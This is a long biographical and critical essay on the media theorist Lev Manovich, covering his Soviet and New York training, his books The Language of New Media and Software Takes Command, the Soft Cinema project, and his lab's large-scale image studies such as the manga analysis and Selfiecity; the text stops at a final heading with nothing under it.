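# Lev Manovich: his career from Moscow to the CUNY Graduate Center, and his main books

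## Training in Moscow and New York, 1975 to 1993

Lev Manovich, born in Moscow in 1960, is an artist and theorist of digital culture who teaches at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York (CUNY). He is known mainly for *The Language of New Media* (2001), a book about websites, computer games and other cultural forms that depend on computers. According to his website, *Dr. Lev Manovich*, the book has appeared in 14 languages. He is also known for cultural analytics, his term for using computers to study very large collections of images. Almost all the evidence about his early years comes from Manovich himself, and much of it dates from decades later.

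### Moscow

In 1975 Manovich, who wanted to be a painter, enrolled in a "mathematical" high school, which added calculus and programming to the ordinary curriculum. The two-year programming course was taught without a computer. In *The Language of New Media*, he recalls that the teacher explained everything at a blackboard, first in a Soviet language called Mir-1 (*mir* means peace) and then in the more standard ALGOL-60. The pupils wrote programs in their notebooks, and the teacher graded them and corrected errors such as a loop without an end, an undeclared variable or a missing semicolon. At the end of the two years, the class made its only visit to a data processing centre, which normally required clearance to enter. Manovich had never seen a computer keyboard before, and his program failed because he had typed the capital letter O for every zero.

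In the same year he began private drawing lessons, which also lasted two years, to prepare for the entrance exam of the Moscow Architectural Institute. Applicants had eight hours to draw a cast of an antique sculpture. A top grade required correct perspective and shading so complete that the initial lines disappeared. Manovich got an A for drawing Venus, which he considers the hardest of the eight casts because its surfaces run smoothly into one another, without the clear facets of male heads such as Socrates. He adds that researchers at the University of Utah invented the standard method for shading solid objects on a computer that same year, 1975, a coincidence he noticed long afterwards. Manovich (2003), in *Self-interview by Lev Manovich for MIT Press*, says that he trained in art and programming at the same time in Moscow but connected them only later.

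At 17 Manovich read *The Structure of the Artistic Text* by Yuri Lotman, a leading Soviet scholar of semiotics, the study of signs and the systems that give them meaning. Lotman wrote about literature, but the book made Manovich think that pictures could be analyzed in the same way, by finding their elements and structures and working out how these produce meaning and aesthetic effect. He calls the book a revelation in *Visual Semiotics, Media Theory, and Cultural Analytics*, an essay he finished after 2020. He then read the psychologist Rudolf Arnheim's *Art and Visual Perception* and Sergei Eisenstein's analysis of picture and sound in his own film *Alexander Nevsky*. By then he hoped that a detailed enough analysis could predict how a viewer would respond.

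In his twenties he gave this up. A writer works in a natural language, which already has words and a grammar, but most images have no such stock to draw on (traffic lights, he notes, are a rare exception). In his example, nobody would notice if a few lines in a Jackson Pollock painting changed shape or colour, because there are hundreds more. Each painting in Josef Albers's series *Homage to the Square* consists of only a few coloured rectangles, so the slightest change in the size or brightness of one makes a different picture. What counts as an element depends on the picture, so nobody can list the elements for all pictures.

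That is a good argument against a universal grammar of images. Rules could still hold for one painter or one series, and Manovich allows for this when he says that one has to examine each image, or each series of similar images, separately. He returned to the question around 2005, once computers could measure millions of images.

Moscow also had an unofficial art scene. In CAA News Today's *Lev Manovich in Conversation with Hunter O'Hanian* (2017), an interview with the director of the College Art Association, Manovich describes how somebody would phone with the address of an apartment where an exhibition would last five hours. Bookshops did not sell foreign books, and people circulated forbidden texts as samizdat, copies they made themselves. Manovich visited exhibitions and also showed his own work. The earliest entry in *Exhibitions*, his list of his shows, is a solo apartment show in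 Moscow in 1980.

Manovich told O'Hanian that growing up in Moscow was "completely responsible for my whole career", because it gave him an alien's view of capitalist culture. That claim is too broad to test, but his writing contains specific examples of this influence. In *On Totalitarian Interactivity*, a post to an email list, Manovich (1996) wrote that the West saw interactive art as a vehicle for democracy, while to someone from Brezhnev's Moscow it looked like another form of manipulation. He compared the internet to a Stalin-era communal apartment, where everybody spies on everybody else. He also put his essays online early, a habit he traces to a Soviet distrust of official channels.

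The sources conflict on whether he left Moscow with a degree. *Lev Manovich*, a profile from the European Graduate School, where he later taught, lists him as a 1979 graduate of the Moscow Institute of Architecture. When O'Hanian credited him with a degree from there, Manovich answered that he had left at 21 without finishing and would have needed two more years. His version is more credible because he had no reason to play down his education. He was also still preparing for the entrance exam until 1977, so a 1979 degree would have required him to finish an architecture course in two years.

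### New York

Manovich moved to New York in 1981. According to the European Graduate School, he enrolled at New York University's Tisch School in 1983 and earned a bachelor's degree in film and television. By 1984, according to *Lev Manovich*, a Rhizome profile from about 2000, he was also working in computer animation at Digital Effects, though in his book he places this work in 1985. Digital Effects was one of the first companies to make three-dimensional computer animation for film and television, and had worked on *Tron*.

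He worked the night shift. One of his machines, a Harris-500 mainframe, computed the animations. Another, a PDP-11, controlled a recorder that put the finished images onto 35mm film. After a few months he had figured out the in-house graphics software and begun making his own images.

Manovich wanted to start with an antique cast, the subject of his entrance exam, but the software could not produce one. It built every object from cubes, cylinders, spheres and similar solids, and a body like that of Venus, whose surfaces join without edges, cannot be divided into such parts. He composed a picture from the solids instead. Whenever he changed the program or the point of view, he pressed the enter key and waited while his terminal redrew the lines one by one. Even so, the computer did in seconds the perspective drawing he had spent years learning to do, and he writes that he wondered what those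 years had been for. A few of the images were included in New York shows of computer art. The art world, which was then paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for work by young painters, took little interest in these shows.

Manovich wrote about the animation business in an early theoretical essay, "'Real' Wars" (1991), the first piece in his collection *All Articles, 1992 - 2007*. He thought that animators, who said they were pursuing realism, were mostly displaying expense. He borrowed the reasoning from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, for whom taste serves to mark social rank. Cheap and expensive animation programs used the same basic algorithms, but only the expensive ones properly removed the jagged edges from a picture, so a smooth image proved that the animator owned costly equipment. A complex animation likewise showed everyone that the client had paid for the labour. In the cheapest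 logo animations the logo simply flew into place, while the top companies built a whole architectural construction around it. Manovich argued that clients did not even want perfect realism, since a picture that passed for ordinary film would have hidden how much they had spent.

This explains rather well why so many logos of the time were chrome and glass. But Manovich quotes no clients and gives no prices, and his two standards conflict. Dirt and irregular texture add detail, so the taste for complexity should have favoured them, yet he says animators avoided them because they feared people would blame cheap equipment.

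In 1988 he received a master's degree from New York University. The biographies agree on the year but name the subject differently. The European Graduate School and Rhizome list it as experimental psychology, while Video History Project's *Lev Manovich* and Monoskop's *Lev Manovich* list it as cognitive science. His own current site, *Dr. Lev Manovich*, gives the most specific name, "Visual Science and Cognitive Psychology". The psychology of vision supplied much of the material for his doctorate. As a graduate student he also studied computer vision, software that extracts information from images.

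### Rochester and the engineering of vision

Manovich took his doctorate in visual and cultural studies at the University of Rochester, in New York State. The field studies the role in society of all kinds of images, including advertisements and technical displays as well as paintings. In *The Mapping of Space*, Manovich (1993) credits this approach to a 1930s essay by William Ivins. Ivins treated perspective as a tool for scientists and businessmen, whereas art historians such as Erwin Panofsky had traced it only through the history of art. According to the European Graduate School, Manovich's supervisors were Mieke Bal and Norman Bryson, who had both applied semiotics to painting. Manovich continued to make art, and in 1990 he showed an installation in Rochester called *The End of Perspective*. In 1993, the year of his doctorate, the University of Chicago Press published *Tekstura: Russian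 Essays on Visual Culture*, an anthology he edited with Alla Efimova.

Sources give different endings for the title of his dissertation, *The Engineering of Vision from Constructivism to ...* The European Graduate School has "Virtual Reality" in one place and "Computer" in another, and Video History Project has "Computers". The thesis traced the origins of computer media and related them to Constructivism, the Soviet avant-garde movement of the 1920s whose members wanted artists to work like engineers. Manovich made the same argument in a group of essays between 1993 and 1995, one of which reuses the title phrase.

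*The Engineering of Vision and the Aesthetics of Computer Art* (Manovich, 1994) starts from the engineer's job of getting the most performance out of the least energy, material and time. Manovich argues that avant-garde artists tried to make looking efficient in the same way. Constructivist designers cut type down to block letters and dropped ornament to get the greatest impact from the least ink. The film-maker Dziga Vertov held that theatre wasted the spectator's effort, while montage took the eye straight to the right thing at the right time. German designers around Kurt Schwitters liked photomontage because a viewer could grasp several images at once. Eisenstein, fresh from engineering school, looked for a unit to measure art's influence on its audience and called it the "attraction".

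In *The Labor of Perception*, Manovich (1995) dates the start of the systematic work to the Second World War. His central figure is the radar operator, whose job required almost no physical effort but a great deal of watching and deciding. He describes how the study of work changed to match. Followers of Frederick Taylor, the American management consultant, had timed the movements of factory workers, and European experts had tried to reduce fatigue. Between 1940 and 1960, attention moved to the mind and how fast it could process information. Psychologists had earlier helped armies by testing recruits and selecting those with good perception. The war required too many operators for this selection, so psychologists helped redesign screens and dials to suit the average person, a practice called human engineering.

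Laboratory experiments that had changed little since the nineteenth century had shown them what the average person could see. Manovich observes that the new jobs reproduced those experiments almost exactly. A radar operator watches for a barely visible dot, just as the subject in a detection experiment reports a barely visible flash in the dark. An anti-aircraft gunner has to identify a plane that appears briefly, as the subject in a recognition experiment has to identify a shape. Pilots were in effect taking a reaction-time test, in which the simplest human response takes about a fifth of a second.

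Radar then produced more information than people could handle. The US Air Force responded with SAGE, an air defence command centre of the mid-1950s. Lincoln Laboratory at MIT developed its displays. Eighty-two officers each watched a screen showing the New England coast, and when one of them saw a moving dot, he pointed a light gun at it to make the computer track it. Manovich counts this as the first interactive computer graphics.

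The next step was to do without the officer. In the early 1960s Lawrence Roberts, a graduate student at MIT, wrote a program that turned a photograph of simple blocks into a line drawing and then identified the solid shapes. He also published the procedure for drawing solids in perspective by computer, and had to go back to German textbooks of the early 1800s for the mathematics. Computer graphics, which automates making images, and computer vision, which automates reading them, therefore started together.

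In *The Mapping of Space*, Manovich gives the longer history and coins the phrase "visual nominalism" for the use of vision to record the shapes and distances of individual things. Perspective serves this purpose because a fixed geometrical rule connects an object with its picture, so one can measure the picture instead. In 1858 Albrecht Meydenbauer, a Prussian building official who had nearly died measuring a cathedral, proposed measuring photographs for this reason. Radar keeps this one function and drops colour, texture and shape, and it works in the dark and without delay. Since radio waves, like light, travel in straight lines, Manovich concludes that radar rests on the principle of perspective. This stretches the word "perspective", because a perspective picture flattens a scene and loses distance, while radar measures distance directly from the time an echo takes to return.

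The argument is strongest on the 1940s and 1950s, where Manovich can quote the psychologists themselves, including a complaint in a 1949 textbook that human operators could not keep up with radar. Artists of the 1920s and the later military engineers shared an ideal of efficiency, but he gives no evidence that anyone at Lincoln Laboratory had learned it from Vertov. The essays also disagree about where automation leads. The 1994 essay describes a second stage in which computers completely replace human vision, while in the 1995 essay he writes that automation makes people monitors of machines rather than replacing them.

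He also drew some advice for artists from this, which he asked readers to take only half seriously. Computer artists could protest against efficiency by designing wasteful and confusing interfaces. Or artists could make art for computers to enjoy. He reasoned that a computer would probably like images that compress well, and so would rank Malevich above Pollock.

In November 1996 Manovich told the members of an email list that he was completing a book called *Visual Labor from Constructivism to Computers*. The European Graduate School's list of his books does not include that title. His large theoretical book, *The Language of New Media*, came out in 2001.

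## Teaching in San Diego and two books on media and software, 1992 to 2013

Manovich started teaching new media art in 1992, a year before he finished his doctorate. After a post at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, he joined the Visual Arts department of the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), as an assistant professor in 1996. He stayed until 2012, according to *Teaching*, the list of positions on his website. The European Graduate School lists his 1999 class "The Language of New Media", so he was teaching the book while he finished writing it.

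In these years he posted his writing to Nettime and Rhizome, two email lists where people argued about new media art and politics. Most of the essays that went into the book appeared there before they appeared in journals, and he got reactions at once. In *The Interface Effect*, the media theorist Alexander Galloway (2012) treats the book as a product of this online community and of the web culture of the late 1990s.

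### The Language of New Media

Manovich wished somebody in the 1890s had kept a proper record of cinema as it emerged, with audience interviews and notes on where film-makers put their cameras. Because nobody did, historians have had to piece the story together from newspaper reports and old programmes. He wanted to leave a better record of computer media in their first decade. He called this a hedged bet because, even if his theory turned out wrong, the book would still preserve possibilities that people had since forgotten.

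He called his method "digital materialism" because he built his theory from a close study of how hardware and software work, instead of bringing one in from outside. The chapters follow the layers of a computer, from digital code to the interface of the operating system, the commands of application programs, the look of the images made with those programs, and the forms of whole works. The last chapter is about how computers have changed film.

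Manovich also drew most of his comparisons from cinema. Film already divided continuous time into 24 samples a second. In his view, that was the hard conceptual step, and the computer only had to turn the samples into numbers. Films had also combined pictures, text and sound for decades before anyone sold "multimedia". In 1887 Thomas Edison and his assistant began work on a cylinder for 42,000 pinpoint photographs, which would have spread 28 minutes over a surface. Manovich concludes that none of these features makes new media new. Older media were not programmable, but once a picture consists of numbers, a program can act on it.

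Some of his parallels are looser. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and Manovich writes that the machine's diagram looks suspiciously like a film projector. But Turing's machine is a computer because it can change what it does next according to what it has just read, while a projector runs through its film the same way every time.

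Manovich sums up the difference between old and new media in five principles. Suppose someone photographs a street with a digital camera, and the image is 1,000 pixels wide and 800 high.

Numerical representation means the picture consists of numbers. The camera measures the light at 800,000 points and gives each measurement a value from a fixed range, such as 0 to 255 for a picture in shades of grey. To brighten the street, a program can add 20 to every value, capping the results at 255.

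Modularity means that parts keep their separate identity when someone combines them. In Photoshop the owner can put the street on one layer and a caption on another, and delete the caption without changing the street. If the photograph goes on a web page, it remains a separate file that can be opened on its own or replaced.

These two principles make the next two possible. Automation means that software can do some of the work of making and finding pictures. Photoshop can correct the contrast of the street photograph or make it look like a Van Gogh painting. A website can fetch the photograph from a database and fit it into a template while the visitor waits, and search software can find other pictures with a similar composition.

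Variability means that the photograph has no final state. The thumbnail, the full-size picture and the version with warmer colours all come from the same data. Magazines used to print millions of identical copies. Manovich connects this with the factory, and variable media with an economy that sells customized goods. He writes, rather drily, that websites assure users that their choices, and therefore their thoughts and desires, are unique.

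Manovich considers transcoding the most important of the five. Programmers use the word for converting a file from one format to another, and he uses it for converting culture into the computer's terms. The photograph is a picture of a street that people can compare with other pictures of streets, but it is also a file with a size, a format and a type of compression, and can be grouped with other files whatever they show. He claims that the way computers organize things gradually changes how the culture organizes them. For instance, someone with ten thousand such photographs might stop arranging them in albums and start searching them by date.

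Anyone can check the first four principles against the photograph. The fifth, transcoding, is a claim about people, and the photograph shows only that the two layers exist. To show that one layer changes the other, Manovich would need evidence of how people's habits and ideas changed, but he mostly gives examples of how designers built things.

The book opens with stills from *Man with a Movie Camera* (1929), Dziga Vertov's silent film of a day in Soviet city life, and has no pictures of software or digital art. In *The MIT Press, self-interview*, Manovich (2001) said he did this to stress how many principles of new media already existed in film and to bring out the avant-garde potential of the new forms.

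In *A Review of The Language of New Media*, a mostly admiring piece in the journal Kairos, Dilger objected that the book's focus on cinema minimizes the influence of print. He granted that Manovich discusses the printed page, and that the emphasis partly reflected a general move from text towards moving images. The objection is still a good one, because the web of the 1990s consisted largely of text, and film history explains little about reading and typing.

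Galloway reports a stronger version from the theorist Mark Hansen, who thought Manovich had modeled the computer user on the motionless film spectator and could not think beyond the rectangular film frame. Galloway finds this unconvincing because the book describes a shift from shots that follow one another to several windows open side by side.

In *Computable Culture and the Closure of the Media Paradigm*, a review in Postmodern Culture, Warner defended Manovich's emphasis on cinema as a conscious strategy that holds a vast subject together. He had reservations about the word "media", however. He argued that digital code "simply is not a medium", because the same information can come out as holes in paper tape, print, a picture on a screen or a simulated voice. Manovich had come close to saying this when he called for a move from media theory to "software theory", but Warner thought he did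 not then make that move.

Galloway worries that Manovich describes the forms of new media but neglects society. He also quotes the critic Brian Holmes, who complained that Manovich had defined new media by the dominant trends of capitalism. Galloway partly defends him, tracing Manovich's distaste for political theory to his Soviet youth. The charge is a little too sweeping, because Manovich does point out, for example, that companies install automated phone menus in the name of choice and thereby pass work from their employees to their customers. But he makes such remarks in passing, and they do not shape his theory.

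### Database and narrative

In 1998 Manovich posted an essay called "Database as a Symbolic Form" on Rhizome, and it became a section of the book. The title alludes to Erwin Panofsky, who had called linear perspective the "symbolic form" of the modern age. Manovich proposed the database as the successor to linear perspective.

Manovich uses "database" more loosely than computer scientists, who mean data structured for fast retrieval. He means any collection of separate items that people can browse or search and that has no built-in order. His examples include the museum CD-ROMs of the 1990s, which let users go through the paintings by date, country or artist, as well as by a tour from room to room. Websites suit the form even better because their owners can always add another link, while a story can hardly stay coherent if someone keeps adding material. Because a narrative arranges events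 in a chain of cause and effect, Manovich called database and narrative "natural enemies".

Manovich thought stories still existed on computers. He argued that practically every new media work is, underneath, a database with one or more interfaces, and that a story is one path through it. He did not count every path as a story, and took his definition from Mieke Bal, his former supervisor, who requires a narrator, an actor and a series of connected events. By that definition, a user who clicks on items in a random order has not told a story, even if the work's makers call it an "interactive narrative".

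Manovich also drew on the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure to make the point. The words of a written sentence are on the page, while the words the writer could have used instead exist only in people's minds. Saussure's followers call the actual sequence the syntagm and each set of alternatives a paradigm. Manovich argued that new media reverse this relationship, because the alternatives are stored in a menu or a folder and the sequence is only a set of links between them.

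Fan's *On the Value of Narratives in a Reflexive Digital Humanities* traces a history of opposing database to narrative back to this essay. In the best-known reply, *Narrative and Database* (2007), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles proposed that the two are "natural symbionts", organisms that live together, rather than enemies. She read Manovich as predicting the triumph of the database, and as suggesting that experimental directors such as Peter Greenaway were eradicating what remained of narrative.

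Manovich invited this reading by writing that it was surprising to find narratives in new media at all. Yet Hayles's word fits his examples in the same section of the book better than "enemies" does. He writes there that database and narrative "produce endless hybrids" and that both are older than any modern technology, noting that the Greeks had encyclopedias as well as epics. He also says that Greenaway does not abandon narrative, and cites his installation of 100 objects representing the world. Greenaway later turned it into an opera whose narrator uses the objects to lead Adam and Eve through human civilization.

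His main example of a work that joins the two is *Man with a Movie Camera*. In a recurring shot, Vertov's wife and editor, Elizaveta Svilova, works beside shelves of film with labels such as "machines", "club" and "the movement of a city". Manovich sees the shelves as a database and thinks parts of the film come close to a printout of it, with shots of machines, then of work, then of leisure. The film is also a catalogue of techniques, including split screens, freeze-frames and superimposed images. Vertov begins with fairly plain footage and introduces the techniques one by one, so that viewers discover along with him what a camera can do. This discovery is the film's story, and Manovich thinks it gives the effects a meaning they lack in most music videos.

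The example is less useful for understanding computers than Manovich suggests. Vertov and Svilova chose one order for the shots on their shelves, and an audience can see only that order. A computer could leave the choice of shots open until the moment of viewing, and Manovich tried this next.

### Soft Cinema

*Soft Cinema* was an installation for the exhibition *Future Cinema*, which ran at the ZKM, a media art centre in Karlsruhe, from November 2002 to March 2003. Manovich shot most of the material himself in Berlin, Tokyo, Riga and elsewhere, in continuous takes with a hand-held camera. The artist and designer Andreas Kratky wrote software that edited a few hundred of these clips into films while people watched.

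In *Soft Cinema*, the project's catalogue, Manovich explains how this worked. Each clip had a set of keywords. A program measured properties such as brightness, contrast and the amount of movement, and a person typed in others, such as the place and the subject. To find the next clip, the software compared every clip in the database with the current one and added points for each property that matched. The filmmaker decided how much weight each property carried. The printed code shows that a higher weight also made the test for a match stricter.

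The catalogue's sample of the database includes a clip of water boiling in a bowl in Japan, with a brightness of 0.29. If brightness could run from 0 to 1 and had a weight of 0.8 (an invented figure), the code would accept any clip with a brightness within 0.1 of 0.29. A clip of people waiting in Berlin, at 0.24, would gain 0.8 points, while a clip of a Berlin tree, at 0.17, would gain none. A different set of rules could match clips by subject instead, or replace only every second clip to cut between two lines of action.

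The software also divided the screen into frames of different sizes and played up to six clips at once. Manovich borrowed this arrangement from computer windows and from television news, where text and charts surround the announcer. The software put the principle of variability into practice. In the seththompson.info interview *Lev Manovich on Database Driven Movies*, he says that the constants of traditional film become variables, and that a film can run forever without repeating the same edits.

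A small set of clips can produce many sequences. Suppose, with numbers that are not from the project, that the software chooses 5 clips from 20 and shows them in order without repeating any. It has 20 choices for the first clip, 19 for the second, then 18, 17 and 16, which multiply to 1,860,480 possible sequences. The matching rules exclude many of them, but Manovich had far more than 20 clips.

That is the number of sequences, not stories. In the first version, the story came from "Texas", a short piece of fiction read aloud over the pictures. The software chose clips to fit the narration only at key moments, and otherwise the pictures ran fairly independently of it. Most of the narrative therefore still came from people, with the database adding variety. Kratky wrote in the catalogue that the resulting films were closer to a database than to an edited film.

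In 2005 Manovich and Kratky published *Soft Cinema: Navigating the Database*, a DVD containing "Texas" and two later films, *Mission to Earth* and *Absences*. Afterimage's *Soft Cinema Review* (2005) described the DVD as Manovich putting his theory into practice.

### Software Takes Command

Manovich worked on his next large theoretical book, *Software Takes Command*, from 2007, the year he founded a research lab called the Software Studies Initiative, until 2012. The title adapts *Mechanization Takes Command*, Sigfried Giedion's 1940s history of how machines entered farming, food and hygiene. Manovich (2013) complains that scholars had written about every aspect of digital culture except the programs that run it. He says readers can probably name the artists who popularized perspective, but not the people behind Photoshop or Word. The book gives some of the history of such software. It also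 takes up the problem Warner had raised about the first book, which is whether it still makes sense to speak of separate media if software can do the work of every older medium.

The central figure is Alan Kay, a computer scientist who led a group at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in the 1970s. Kay wanted to build the Dynabook, a personal computer the size of a notebook, on which even children could write, draw, compose music and make their own tools. He called the computer a metamedium because it can imitate existing media and also support media that nobody has invented yet. The imitation usually adds something. For example, a page on a screen looks like paper, but a reader can search it. The metamedium is never finished, because anyone who can program can add a new technique.

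Manovich calls the transfer of older media into software "softwarization". In Photoshop, for example, some tools imitate a technique from one craft, such as painting with a brush or lightening part of a photograph in a darkroom. Others, such as copy and paste, work in much the same way on a photograph, a drawing or a paragraph of text. Because one program contains both kinds, a designer can paint on a photograph, set type across it and blur the whole image.

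After Effects, a program for animation and visual effects, did the same for moving pictures. Film editors, typographers and animators used to work with different equipment and methods. In After Effects, video, lettering and drawings are layers in one composition, and the user can move, fade or distort any of them with the same controls. Letters can move like cartoon characters, and a virtual camera can travel among still photographs. Manovich calls this "deep remixability" because designers mix the techniques of different media as well as their contents. He distinguishes it from ordinary multimedia, where a text and a video appear side by side on a page but neither changes the other.

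He also gives the example of a small studio in Seoul, photographed in 2006, that took the pictures of Samsung's phones for advertisements around the world. Its staff retouched the photographs in Photoshop. The stills then went into a television commercial, where they looked like film footage and let viewers see every detail of the phones.

In answer to his question, Manovich first argues that "there is only software". What people can do with a digital photograph depends on the program that opens it: a simple viewer lets them look and zoom, while Photoshop lets them separate it into parts. A medium inside a computer is therefore a type of data together with the operations that software offers for it. He then argues that distinct media still exist and have not merged into a single "monomedium". He compares them to species that evolve and produce hybrids, so their number grows. There are no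 longer just a few media, each with its own material and tools.

The definition is better than the slogan because the type of data limits what software can do. A photograph stored as pixels does not become editable music when somebody opens it in another program. The slogan also leaves out hardware. Galloway's list of rival accounts of new media includes those of Friedrich Kittler and Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, who consider hardware at least as important as software. Manovich's own work partly supports them. In a passage of *The Language of New Media* that Dilger quotes, he explains that CD-ROM designers turned to loops and collage because of hardware limitations. *Soft Cinema* used small, low-resolution frames in 2002 because high-definition equipment cost too much.

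## The research lab, the move to CUNY and the study of images by the million

### A lab in San Diego and New York

In September 2005 Calit2, a computing and telecommunications institute on the San Diego campus, hosted a demonstration of a display with 55 thirty-inch screens. Two months later Manovich applied to the American Council of Learned Societies for a grant to study pictures on similar displays. Scientists already used computers to find patterns in large data sets, and he wanted to do the same with the images of a whole movement or period, such as all the Dutch landscapes of the seventeenth century. The lab he later started, the Software Studies Initiative, included part of the proposal in its timeline *Cultural analytics history* (2009).

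Calit2 and the university's Center for Research in Computing and the Arts provided the money for the lab in April 2007. In *Job search*, an advertisement posted on Nettime that May, Manovich (2007) offered $38,000 to $42,000 a year to a researcher who would work with him and Noah Wardrip-Fruin, an assistant professor of communication. The stated aims were to study software from a humanities perspective and to find out what humanists could do with the latest scientific computing, with no mention of images. But Calit2 wanted new uses for its giant displays, and within weeks Manovich and Wardrip-Fruin had written a white paper on cultural analytics. In November, Jeremy Douglass, who had just finished a dissertation on interactive fiction, took the job, as Wardrip-Fruin (2007) announced in *From Command Lines to Software Studies*.

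Calit2 gave the lab space, technical staff and the use of HIPerSpace, a wall of 70 monitors almost 32 feet wide. Graduate students did much of the work. William Huber and Tara Zepel came from visual arts, and So Yamaoka, a computer scientist, wrote software for the wall. Ramsey (2009), writing for the university, reported a joint award from the Department of Energy and the National Endowment for the Humanities of 330,000 hours on the department's supercomputers. The Software Studies Initiative (2012) announced $477,000 from the Mellon Foundation for tools to analyze large collections of images and video.

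Accounts of the lab's founding differ. O'Hanian, in his interview with Manovich, dated it to 2008, but the funding and the job advertisement date from 2007. Manovich's website calls him the lab's "founder" in one place and says he "co-founded" it in another. "Co-founded" is fairer, because the lab's own page (Software Studies Initiative, 2007) lists Wardrip-Fruin as a co-founder.

In January 2013, after 16 years of teaching in an art department, Manovich moved to the CUNY Graduate Center as a professor of computer science. The Graduate Center's press release, *Renowned Digital Humanities Expert Lev Manovich Joining Graduate Center (CUNY) Faculty*, said he would lead research in digital humanities, the use of computers to study literature, history and art. His first course taught students to analyze and visualize large sets of images and video with free software. The lab kept its office at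 Calit2 and opened another in New York, and in *Software Studies Initiative is expanding*, Manovich (2012) offered two doctoral students $125,000 each in funding over five years. In 2016, according to Manovich's website, the lab became the Cultural Analytics Lab. The new name suited it better because most of its projects had been about images.

### Measuring pictures

Scholars of 1940s Hollywood could hope to know their field by watching the films, because there were a limited number of them. By 2017, Manovich told CAA News Today, people were sharing more than two billion images a day. Even a much smaller collection is too big for one viewer. In *How to Compare One Million Images?*, Manovich, Douglass and Zepel (2011) calculated that viewing a million comic-book pages for a minute each, eight hours a day, would take almost six years.

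Manovich objected to having a computer sort the pictures into selfies, portraits and still lifes, because this would only confirm what he already knew and miss any genre that nobody had named yet. Words are also too coarse to describe some visual differences. On a single page of manga, or Japanese comics, an artist may draw hair in several ways that have no separate names. A similar difficulty had ended his early search, inspired by Lotman, for the elements of pictures. A computer can avoid the problem by measuring pixels, which does not require anyone to identify the elements first.

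The lab starts with a collection of images, with their dates and places if possible. A program measures "features" of each image, such as its average brightness, its colours or the number of lines. Another program then places every image on a chart, using two of these measurements as coordinates. Manovich calls this media visualization, because the chart shows the pictures themselves instead of dots. Finally, a person looks for clusters, gaps and oddities in the chart, and goes back to the individual pictures to find out what caused them.

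Three invented photographs can serve as an example: a street at night, a pale beach and a fruit stall. The program gives each pixel a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 and a saturation from 0 (grey) to 255 (the most vivid colour). The night photograph has only four pixels, with brightness values of 20, 30, 40 and 70, which add up to 160 and so have a mean of 40. Their saturation values of 10, 20, 30 and 60 have a mean of 30. The program therefore places the photograph 40 steps to the right and 30 steps up.

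| Invented photograph | Mean brightness (steps right) | Mean saturation (steps up) |
|---|---|---|
| Street at night | 40 | 30 |
| Pale beach | 200 | 60 |
| Fruit stall | 180 | 200 |

The beach is about 141 steps from the fruit stall on this chart and 163 from the night street. The beach and the street are both rather colourless, but they differ so much in brightness that the beach is closer to the fruit stall. Somebody who cared about subject matter would want a different chart. An average also ignores where things are in the picture. If a program shuffled all the pixels of the beach at random, the photograph would turn into noise but stay in exactly the same place on the chart.

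In *Style space*, Manovich (2011) measured the same two properties in 776 paintings by Vincent van Gogh, about 86% of his estimated output, using medians instead of means. The early dark paintings formed one cluster and the later, lighter ones another. Art historians already knew that van Gogh's colours grew lighter, but the chart also shows how far the two groups spread, which is hard to judge from a book of reproductions.

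The lab's best-known early project used manga. In autumn 2009 it downloaded 1,074,790 pages from 883 series on OneManga.com, a site where fans posted their own translations. It arranged the pages by how widely their greys varied and by entropy, a measure of unpredictability that tends to be high for detailed pages. The more convincing discovery came from a chart of a single series, *One Piece*. When the researchers plotted the brightness of 9,745 pages in order of publication, they saw repeated dips that turned out to be flashbacks, which the artist sets against a black background. This pattern was not apparent from three sample pages from different years.

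Manovich and his colleagues drew a much larger conclusion from the full million pages. They argued that the idea of "style" stops working for very large collections, because the pages filled the chart without falling into separate groups. Two measurements per page cannot support that conclusion. Douglass, Huber and colleagues (2010) conceded in *One million manga pages* that other features, such as composition or the drawing of faces, might reveal distinct styles. Categories can also be useful without gaps between them, as colour names are even though colours shade into one another.

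The 2011 article describes *Vampire Knight*, a series for teenage girls, as more detailed than *One Piece*, but the average entropies it prints, 5.1 for *Vampire Knight* and 5.6 for *One Piece*, would make *One Piece* the more detailed.

### Selfiecity

In New York Manovich turned to photographs on social media. The lab had already published Phototrails in 2013, a study of 2.3 million Instagram photos from 13 cities. Selfiecity followed in 2014 and compared selfies from Bangkok, Berlin, Moscow, New York and São Paulo. Manovich directed it, and the designer Moritz Stefaner led the visualization.

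The team collected 656,000 Instagram photos, which National Geographic (2014) dates to 4–12 December 2013. According to the project's website, Selfiecity, the team then drew 120,000 at random, 20,000 to 30,000 for each city. Between two and four workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, judged whether each photo showed a single selfie. The team kept the top 1,000 for each city, all of which at least two workers had accepted. Three more experienced workers checked these and guessed each person's age and gender. Software located the eyes, nose and mouth and estimated head angle and expression. Team members then reviewed the photos themselves, removed mistakes and chose 640 for each city, or 3,200 in all.

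Only 3 to 5% of the photos were selfies. Women outnumbered men in every city, by 1.3 to 1 in Bangkok, 1.9 to 1 in Berlin and 4.6 to 1 in Moscow. The estimated median age was 23.7, and it was lowest in Bangkok (21.0) and highest in New York (25.3). Among people over 30, men posted more selfies than women. On a scale of smiling from 0 to 1, Bangkok averaged 0.68, São Paulo 0.64 and Moscow 0.53. Women tilted their heads by 12.3 degrees on average, and by 16.9 in São Paulo, while men averaged 8.2.

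The finding that selfies are rare is the most useful, because it contradicts what most people assumed in 2013. But it depends on a narrow definition. Ramsey notes that the team counted only pictures of one person and left out group selfies, which were becoming popular. The other results describe people who posted publicly on Instagram during about a week in December, and may not hold for the rest of a city. Some of the groups are also small. If the Moscow ratio applies to the final 640 photos, only about 114 show men, and even fewer show men over 30. Strangers guessed people's age and gender, and the automatic face analysis is "rudimentary", according to the website.

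Elizabeth Losh, a San Diego colleague, argues in an essay on the same website that a selfie is as much about being in a place as about showing a face. Selfiecity measured faces, so it could measure how far a woman in São Paulo tilted her head, but not whether she wanted friends to notice where she was.

The project also does not quite fit Manovich's case against known categories, because it began with one, the selfie, and sorted the results by city, age and gender. Yet it produced a surprise, so starting from a familiar category does not have to confirm what everybody knows. Manovich described the project better when he told Wired that he wanted to confront generalizations about selfies with data.

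### Broadway and the world

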